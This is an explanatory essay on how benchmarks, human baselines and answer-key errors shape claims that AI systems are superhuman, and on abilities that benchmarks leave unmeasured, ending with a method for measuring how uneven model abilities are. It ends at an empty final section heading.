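# Superhuman AI claims and the abilities that benchmarks do not measure

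## What does it mean to call an AI system superhuman?

Researchers, companies and journalists call an AI system superhuman when it does something better than people do. The word suited game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best Go players about twenty years later. For systems that read, write, program or reason, the evidence is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known example is ImageNet, which tests how well systems sort photographs by what they show. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network set off the boom in deep learning when it won on ImageNet by a wide margin in 2012. People's performance on the same test is called the human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit,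 Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention among machine-learning researchers of treating a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, passes that baseline.

The claims have since grown broader. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, might have arrived or be close. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how good a system is from how many kinds of thing it can do, which such statements conflate. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. "Superhuman" describes only how good a system is, so the word means little without a stated task and comparison group.

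### The parts of a claim

George Hotz (geohot), the programmer behind the neural-network library tinygrad, compared his own coding with that of AI models in a November 30, 2026 blog post, *AI is Now Smarter than Me*. He wrote that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often writes a better small block of code than he would, and that Google's Gemini Neon beats him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. He also reported that a group of Anthropic models built a server that performed better than any he could write, "at least with any sort of time control".

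Hotz provides most of what a claim needs, including the tasks, a comparison group of one expert (himself), and a time limit. His scoring rule is weaker, since he relied on his own judgment for the small blocks of code. The one exercise with hidden tests was a programming assignment that he gave to several models. Astra alone passed every test, but Hotz reports no score of his own, so the result only compares models with one another. The post's title goes from "better than me at these programming jobs" to "smarter than me", a step that no test result in the post supports by itself.

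Each of these parts can change whether a system counts as superhuman. For example, the scoring rule of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, counts the actions a player needs to finish a level but not a model's reasoning steps, tool calls or internal retries. The rule penalises blind trial and error, as intended, but a system could compute for an hour before every move and still tie with a person who played on instinct.

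The comparison group matters just as much. The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing them, describes the human study behind that figure. The study recruited 486 members of the public and had ten newcomers try each game. A game stayed in the set only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The 100% figure therefore follows from how the games were selected, and as many as eight in ten players could have failed a given game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median action count among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

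Whether an AI outperforms people can depend on the test conditions. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI's scores with those of contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gave a single response per run. It is hard to say which side that favours. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), people could submit answers to a puzzle site until one was right, with no explicit penalty for wrong ones. The human times come from the five fastest solvers of each puzzle, some of whom may have used AI themselves. Sometimes the result depends entirely on the time limit. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does on his own, only more slowly. By that account, Astra beats Goertzel under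 a deadline but at best matches him without one.

An AI system's score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make, through prompts, tools, training and computing time, to bring out the best a model can do. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of grid puzzles from ARC, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 a puzzle. Models of that period did well on these puzzles only when testers supplied the coloured grids as rows of numbers, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A tester who used pictures and had a small budget would have reported a much lower score for o3. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from poor elicitation, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*,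 Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a system together with its tools, though they concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### One score, several verdicts

Whether an AI system counts as superhuman depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions about whether a contract clause is enforceable, and an AI system gets 78% of them right.

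| Comparison group | Score | The system, at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 61% | superhuman |
| Average contract lawyer | 78% | level |
| Majority vote of five such lawyers | about 93% | far below |
| Best lawyer tested | 95% | far below |

All four rows are correct, and a press release could truthfully use only the top one. In the voting row, if each lawyer answers each question correctly with probability 0.78, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of five are right is 0.78⁵ + 5 × 0.78⁴ × 0.22 + 10 × 0.78³ × 0.22², or about 0.93. Real lawyers tend to miss the same questions, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, benchmark designers often pool answers, which can produce a strong human baseline from a group of average ability.

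The right comparison group depends on the question. Burnell and colleagues, who want to track progress toward general intelligence, propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the share of them that a system outperforms. That suits their purpose, but such a sample would contain hardly any contract lawyers, so a system could reach its 99th percentile and still give worse advice than an ordinary law firm. They also caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. The olympiad study partly solves this by giving two reference points, the mean of all contestants and the mean of the gold medalists, who are roughly the top twelfth.

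### SQuAD and SuperGLUE

The field has already gone through one round of claims that AI is superhuman at language. SQuAD, from 2016, tested whether programs could find the shortest stretch of a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question, and a second version in 2018 added questions with no answer. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a test made up of eight language tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At the time, programs built on Google's language model BERT trailed people on the test by nearly 20 points. Four years later, the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard and thirtieth on the leaderboard for SQuAD's second version.

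*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how benchmark makers had produced the human scores for tests of natural language understanding (NLU). It found that the best systems outscored people on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks, counting two diagnostic sets. On seven of the ten, the systems answered every question but people answered only a sample. The worst case was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where people answered 100 of 3,245. They scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With a random sample of 100 questions, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could be due to chance.

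The people had also worked under poor conditions. Their pay ranged from $23.75 an hour down to $3.60 on ReCoRD, a reading task where the machines had a clear lead. SQuAD's makers advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. In the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from marking one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, which Declerck and colleagues think probably understated human ability. Most SuperGLUE tasks instead used a majority vote of several workers, which raises the human score. One could call much of this a failure to elicit human ability, because engineers had spent months tuning the systems and nobody had made a comparable effort with the people.

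The answer keys also had problems. One SuperGLUE question asks what factors change the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. To see how common real ambiguity was, the researchers gave six items from the word-meaning task to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most participants disagreed with the official answer. On one of these, they voted 17 to 7 against the official answer that "fall" means the same in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces".

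Faulty answer keys lower people's scores more than machines', because a machine can learn the key's patterns from its training examples. In one SuperGLUE task, when a speaker says "I don't think" something is true, the key nearly always labels it "false". A careful reader objects that doubting a statement does not make it false, but a program learns to give the label in the key. When an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, the gap between people and systems shifted in people's favour by more than three points on average.

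Declerck and colleagues conclude that evidence for superhuman language ability was missing, but that without properly matched tests nobody could claim the systems were not superhuman either. This seems right, because low pay and errors in the answer key lower the measured human score, combining answers by vote raises it, and small samples can shift it in either direction.

Problems with human baselines extend beyond older benchmarks that used cheap crowd work. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, used a framework based on measurement theory to review 113 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. Bean, Kearns and colleagues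 (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which would have flagged the BoolQ lead.

Developers can mostly fix this problem by documenting their human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the baseline, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of reference.

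### From the test to the ability

If a system outscores motivated experts on the same questions, and the answer key is accurate, it has beaten those people on that test. The broader claim in Hotz's title requires a further inference.

In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", based on benchmarks named for abilities such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell replied, in an article whose title repeats the headline and adds "Really?", that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. A benchmark's name describes what its makers hoped to test, and she gives four reasons a high score may not show that ability. The test questions may have been in the training data. The system may have trained on very similar questions and be matching patterns. It may use a shortcut,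 like the program that classified skin cancers partly by whether the photograph contained a ruler, which doctors more often lay beside malignant growths. Or the score may not correlate with real-world performance as it does in people.

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and an answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the right number. A high score is evidence of mathematical reasoning only to the extent that such problems represent that ability more broadly. Similarly, people who set calculator-free exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on such an exam would not predict how well the model handles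 large numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

A test that works on people may not work on machines. Psychologists often test theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs of their own, by telling a child a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, then asking where Sally will look for it. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) objects that many AI benchmarks for theory of mind use only this false-belief test, although psychologists mean far more by the term. Children who pass tend to have the rest of the skill too, but no one has justified assuming the same of a language model.

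Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and a group of people simple grid puzzles, and asked for the rule as well as the solution. She reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* that when the solution was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A stated rule may not be the one the solver used, and people too can do things that they explain badly. Newer models may also do better. But the experiment shows how equal accuracy scores can come from different abilities.

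Benchmark scores can also understate a system's ability. The first ChatGPT, without special training for the task, scored 58.0% on a SuperGLUE task of picking the more plausible of two causes or effects, which is little better than guessing. The best specialised system scored 99.4%. Ranking the two by that score would have badly underrated ChatGPT, the more versatile system. Some of the shortfall was presumably due to how its answers were elicited, and some to the narrowness of the test, which did not measure ChatGPT's other abilities.

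All this applies where a test exists. A measured domain is a kind of ability with a test that still separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Short programming problems with automatic checks have long been an example. An unmeasured domain has no test, or only one that measures part of the ability or a proxy for it. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Since current models can be very good at one task and poor at a closely related one, outperforming people in a measured domain does not show whether a system would do so in an unmeasured one.

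### Claims that hold as stated

Despite these criticisms, a claim that an AI system is superhuman can be plainly true if it is narrow and fully stated, as it is in chess. The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800, and the best chess programs about 3,700. Under the standard rating formula, a lead of D rating points gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, so a lead of 860 gives an expected score of more than 99 out of 100 over 100 games. The figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but no plausible correction would make the best human stronger than the best program.

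Claims of superhuman performance in chess avoid the problems that affect such claims on SuperGLUE. The comparison group includes every human player, even the world champion, and Declerck and colleagues contrast Deep Blue's match against Kasparov with the vague "human baseline" of language research. Both sides play the same game by the same rules, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. Most importantly, being good at chess means winning chess games, so the test measures the ability directly.

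The claim also covers only the game itself. Beating every grandmaster is no evidence of skill at military strategy, or even at chess with altered rules. Hotz's remark about GPU kernels is similarly narrow, and it can be tested by timing his kernels and the model's on the same chip. A lawyer's advice or a manager's judgment can't be measured so directly, so a claim of superhuman skill there has to rest on a chosen proxy, which raises all the questions about proxies that SuperGLUE left open.

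## What can a benchmark fail to register?

Benchmarks miss abilities that their tasks don't cover. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions about contract clauses, for example, doesn't test whether an AI system can calm an angry client or advise against suing. A system could be hopeless at both, or better at both than any lawyer, and get the same score. Benchmarks also have a limited range. Once a system answers about as well as the people who wrote the answer key, a better system may score no higher, and sometimes scores lower.

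### Abilities that no test covers

Developers announce a new model with a table of benchmark results, the numbers they work hardest to raise. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) examined which mental abilities these tables leave out. They use the title phrase for brain functions that shape what people do but leave few traces in the text and images AI systems learn from. They collected all 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and sorted them using an existing three-tier scheme of cognitive functions. The first tier holds functions that AI systems already perform well, such as language comprehension and face recognition. The second holds those with partial progress, such as planning, logical reasoning and working memory. The third holds functions that AI research has rarely explored, including social reasoning, empathy,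 lifelong learning and cognitive flexibility, the ability to drop a strategy that has stopped working.

Almost all the benchmarks were in the second tier. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles with unfamiliar rules that requires cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, a customer-support test that requires social reasoning. The shortage of third-tier benchmarks is more convincing because the researchers classified each benchmark by the highest tier it probes, so a test with any real social element should have counted as third-tier.

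Still, the count is rough. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, do the sorting 50 times, which shows whether the labels are stable but not whether they are right. The third tier consists by definition of rarely explored functions, so few benchmarks should be expected to test them. The three models date from late 2025, and launch documents omit any tests that developers keep private. A survey today would also include ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions and would presumably count as a test of flexibility.

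Labour statistics provide a list of abilities compiled independently of AI research. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps in a browser or other software. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Many of the neglected fields consist largely of digital work. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%.

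Wang and colleagues find a similar imbalance when they sort by activity instead of occupation. Benchmark tasks concentrate on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters in it. Very few tasks involve "Interacting with Others", one of the four main groups of activities, though most jobs do. A language model also did this mapping, but two people checked a sample of 90 tasks, and agreement was around 90%. Mineault and colleagues started from psychology and Wang and colleagues from employment data, and both found that benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people.

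Even these maps make coverage look better than it is, because a benchmark can count towards an activity while testing only a small part of it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigned 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's work activities and found none for physical or managerial activities. One of the benchmarks it assigned to "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People" is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, although answering these is very different from interviewing a job applicant.

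*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows the same problem by reporting coverage next to each score. AI systems scored 0.88 on the tasks for economists, but those tasks covered only two of the ten work activities that the study lists as relevant to the job. For market research analysts, the score was 0.93, with one of eleven activities covered. Without the coverage figures, a reader would easily take each score as a grade for the whole occupation.

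Surveys like these depend on someone drawing up a list of abilities. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the list from inside a language model. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, most of which can be labeled with a concept. They run a benchmark's questions through the model, measure how strongly each concept activates, and divide that by the average for all concepts to get the concept's coverage. A coverage of 1 is average, and a concept with coverage near 0 hardly appears in the benchmark.

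An analysis of ten common benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, found that a few concepts dominate, among them discussions of English Premier League football. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing altogether. Several concerned law, and others concerned the assistant's own instructions, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user requests role-play. Keeping those boundaries matters for a chatbot with millions of users, but the designers of a mathematics or common-sense test would have had no reason to think of it.

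The method can find gaps only in concepts that the autoencoder represents. It also detects concepts rather than abilities, and a question can mention a lawsuit without testing legal judgment. A language model classified at most about a third of Llama's concepts as relevant to any one benchmark. A missing concept is therefore a reason to look closer, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmark should include it.

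### Why these abilities go untested

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can state in a few sentences and whose results they can check easily, and programming meets both conditions. In other fields they face obstacles, often more than one at a time.

Many decisions have no agreed right answer. Two capable executives may disagree about whether to close a factory, and no answer key could show that either is wrong. A panel of experts can grade such decisions instead, as in *EuroExec* (2026), a study of language models on executive decision tasks. But *EuroExec* warns that another panel would give different scores, and that newer models become harder to add as the organisers lose access to the original experts. Expert time is also expensive, so a panel that grades one set of models may never grade the next.

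Other decisions do have a right answer, but it takes years to become clear. A company may not know for three years whether it hired the right director, and by then developers will have replaced the model under test several times.

Some abilities, such as negotiating, teaching and leading a team, only show when other people are involved. People cost money and behave differently each time, so designers often simulate them instead. Hudson describes τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, as a test with simulated users. A high score on such a test shows that an agent can handle a simulated customer, but real customers may be harder or easier.

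Other tests would be unethical. No review board would let researchers test on real patients whether a chatbot can talk them out of taking their medicine. Testers have to use milder substitutes, and this limitation matters most for dangerous abilities. Finally, some abilities produce little data to collect. Mineault and colleagues point out that people monitor their own thinking in private and that a flash of insight happens only once.

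A benchmark run once also misses whatever a system would learn with practice. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that if a system improves through repeated attempts, tests before release cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. Epoch AI tests for this improvement by having AI systems play a long strategy board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, the systems had shown little if any improvement from one game to the next.

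None of these obstacles has much to do with how hard an ability is for a machine, so a missing test is not enough to show that AI systems are weak in that area. For example, a review board's refusal to approve an experiment on persuasion is not evidence of how persuasive a model is. Mineault and colleagues argue that thin data leads to poor performance, and they may well be right about some abilities.

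### Systems that are better than their graders

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, explains the problem of range with an imaginary history of chess. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI played decently but was no match for a grandmaster. Suppose researchers had measured progress by asking grandmasters to grade chess programs' moves. This would have worked for decades, because programs that agreed more often with grandmasters would also have won more games. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, since the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. A decade later every leading program was stronger than the best human, and a program could have lost marks for playing a better move than the one the grader preferred.

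A grandmaster who loses every game to a chess program can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly stronger. Researchers know the difference from matches between programs. According to Manheim, those matches showed that programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until around ten years after Deep Blue's victory.

Chess matches show whether a system can beat grandmasters, so nobody had to rely on grandmasters' grades. Medicine, law and management have no equivalent test, so expert grades are often the only measure available. Manheim concludes that as systems approach the top human level in such fields, people will often lose the ability to tell whether the systems have passed it.

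*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the limit more formally, describing a judge by the groups of things that the judge cannot tell apart. If a grandmaster considers two moves equally good, the moves belong to one group, and the grandmaster's grades cannot separate a program that finds the first from a program that finds the second. Such a judge can establish that two performances differ but not that they are the same, so experts who find an AI system "level" with them have established only that they saw no difference. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests combining judges who confuse different things, since together they may make distinctions that the best of them would miss.

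Errors in an answer key can cause a benchmark to rank a less accurate system above a perfect one. Suppose experts write the key for a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and get 95 right. A perfect system disagrees with the five wrong entries and scores 95%. A system that has learned to copy the experts, including their errors, scores 100%, though its true accuracy is 95%.

Scores in between are ambiguous. Suppose a system agrees with the key on S questions, and the key is wrong on k of them. The system is then right on the other S − k questions and on the 5 − k questions where it rejects a wrong entry, for a total of S + 5 − 2k correct answers.

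| Score against the key | Lowest possible true accuracy | Highest possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 97% | 92% | 98% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

If the experts who labeled a benchmark got 5% of the answers wrong, a score of 95% could belong to a flawless system or to one that makes twice as many mistakes as the experts. Any score above 95% includes some copied errors, so a developer who keeps tuning a system to raise its score past that point is training it to repeat the experts' mistakes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compared noisy labels with cleaned ones and found similar problems in practice. Errors in test data made models look worse than they were. Errors in validation data, which developers use to choose among versions of a model, led to choosing versions with lower true performance.

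The problem becomes serious only near the top of the scale, and designers can estimate where that is. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and warns that a much higher score would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model it reports scored 86.13%, which left about 11 points for measuring improvement. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one listener's verdicts on 197 clips, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong.

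Manheim's medical examples show what happens past that point. In one, a system detects cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see it. The answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the detection counts as a false alarm and the system appears worse than the radiologists. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, someone could correct the record, although Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. With treatment, there may be no later evidence. Doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, so the patient would never take the drug and nobody would learn that it would have worked.

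*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a statistical method for estimating whether a model beats the average human annotator when nobody knows the true answers. When two annotators label the same item differently, at least one of them must be wrong, so frequent disagreement limits how accurate the annotators can be on average. By this method, some models had already passed the average annotator at judging whether a text is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. However, the average annotator is easy to beat, because the crowd workers who labelled many language benchmarks had little time and were paid little. The method also doesn't show how much better than the average annotator a model is.

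### Domains where better performance still shows

Games avoid this problem because programs are measured against their opponents. If one program beats another in 80 of 100 games, it is stronger at the game, even if no human understands why.

A benchmark can register superhuman ability in mathematics when a computer program can check the proofs. Checking a proof takes far less skill than finding one, so people can know that a system has proved a theorem even if every mathematician who tried had failed. This works only for precisely stated questions. A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem was worth proving or a new definition was useful.

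In other domains, answers can be checked against later events. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to an election result can be scored after the votes are counted, even by someone who is worse at forecasting. Driving is similar, because insurers and regulators can count accidents. But measured outcomes show how far an ability extends only if the task gets hard enough. Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but adds that they keep to the speed limit, so the figures do not show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

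Even when nobody knows the right answer, contradictions between a system's answers can show that it has made a mistake. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the person's criminal record. Passing such checks proves much less than failing them, since a system can be consistently wrong.

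### Can benchmark designers keep up?

People who build benchmarks are less worried. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski respond to the claim that AI systems now master new tests too quickly for testing to be worthwhile. Burnham argues that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark. Adamczewski accepts that harder tests cost more, but expects people to pay for them because the answers matter more as AI becomes more powerful. Their example of a durable test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that several experts reviewed one by one, and which Burnham estimates lasted about two years.

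Some tests can keep getting harder. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code. The correct output for any input is whatever the original program prints, so the designers can choose programs from ten lines to tens of millions of lines long without needing a grader who could write them. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify.

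This reply is convincing about range where a reliable check exists. It holds even though, according to the podcast, AI systems had already completed many of MirrorCode's tasks before the benchmark came out. Adamczewski guessed that one of those tasks would have taken an experienced engineer several weeks without AI help. Burnham points out that a test still measures something if systems pass it on the day of release, and MirrorCode's designers can make the test harder by picking a bigger program.

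A benchmark is weaker where an expert has to supply the answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current systems. Easier questions no longer separate those systems, and none of them can answer much harder ones. As systems improve, designers need ever rarer experts to write questions, and the cost per question rises faster and faster. The firm that pays for the questions gets only part of the benefit, so it invests less than would be best for society.

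The model assumes that the cost accelerates rather than deriving it. The paper's evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour and stands to gain from a high price. But the model seems right that the cost rises, and if anything it understates the increase. Once a system is better than every expert, no amount of money will buy a reliable answer key, unless the answers are easier to check than to find.

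Testers could try using AI systems as graders. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the loss of capable human evaluators an "existential" problem for benchmarking, and is sceptical that AI judges will solve it. AI judges are biased towards models similar to themselves, and correcting this bias requires some human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction at most doubles the effective number of human labels. A tester with 500 human-graded answers and unlimited AI verdicts therefore gets at most the precision of 1,000 human-graded answers. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

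Dynamic benchmarks are meant to get harder as models improve. Their designers alternate between training a model and collecting new examples that it gets wrong. However, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. The proof does not show that progress always stalls.

The designers concede more about coverage. Burnham says benchmarks have rarely existed outside mathematics, science and coding, and he finds the existing ones for creative writing neither deep nor compelling. Exceptions include APEX-Agents, which uses detailed marking schemes for tasks in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two collections of professional work that rely on human graders.

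Burnham also suggests having AI work assessed by the judges who already assess people's work. Google submitted its system's solutions to the International Mathematical Olympiad anonymously, and the contest's judges marked them alongside the students'. Burnham proposes doing the same with short-story competitions, and Adamczewski adds academic peer review. This would broaden coverage at modest cost, but it brings back the problem of range. Mathematicians can verify proofs they could not have found, but a story that is better than the jury can appreciate can win first prize at most, and may well lose.

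The broadest tests so far look increasingly unlike benchmarks. In an August article, Epoch AI highlights Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more testing of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. Running a café involves staff, suppliers, customers and months of decisions, which covers most of what the occupation surveys found missing. But such a test has no fixed tasks and usually no human baseline. Any profit may be due to the location or the staff, and a rival model cannot take the same test.

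## How uneven are the abilities of current models?

Gaps in benchmark coverage matter more because AI systems have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical human tester, but it completes fewer than two thirds of a set of everyday office tasks. Researchers call a profile jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is very different from the human one.

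### Where the idea comes from

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. If he was right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

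*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" and reported a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some were given 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing products and writing a press release. In this group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

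The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, although the spreadsheet looked sufficient. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The two kinds of task seemed similar in difficulty, so the consultants had no easy way to know when to distrust the model.

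The researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such problems exist and that professionals fail to spot them, but not how common they are in consulting. GPT-4 is also long obsolete, and a current model would probably read the interviews properly.

### Measuring unevenness

"Jagged" was a loose description until *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a way to calculate jaggedness. The method compares a model with a human population on each task in a chosen list. If the model scores x, and people have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the model's z-score is (x − μ)/σ, which is how many standard deviations it is above or below the human mean. Any z-score beyond a limit C, for example 3, is clipped to that limit so that one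 extreme result can't outweigh the rest.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's clipped z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's mean z-score. J ranges from 0 to C. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at every task has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse. J therefore measures how much a model's pattern of abilities differs from the human pattern, regardless of how capable the model is overall.

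Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 problems, human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the early set of grid puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's J is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and apparently much less jagged.

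That conclusion depends on which abilities are in the list. Suppose both models are two standard deviations worse than people at a third ability that nobody has tested. Adding it raises J to 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one. The newer model is then slightly more jagged, because its strengths have grown while the untested weakness has stayed the same. If the untested ability is instead a great strength, at the upper limit of 3, most of the smoothing remains.

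| Abilities included | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and visual reasoning | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus an untested ability at −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| The same, plus an untested ability at +3 | 1.71 | 1.07 |

The two models are equally jagged if both score about −1.5 relative to people on the missing ability, and the newer one is more jagged if both score lower. Morris and colleagues call their two-task scenario simplified and use it only to illustrate the method. But a longer list of tasks has the same problem if they all come from well-tested fields, as most benchmark tasks do.

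J also depends on whom the models are compared with. The AIME entrants are strong mathematics students, whom the paper treats as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures come from ordinary people. Average adults would solve few AIME problems, if any, so both models would presumably reach the upper limit in mathematics when compared with them. J would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. The downward trend would remain, but both models would look considerably more jagged than the published figures suggest.

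### Puzzle games and paid work

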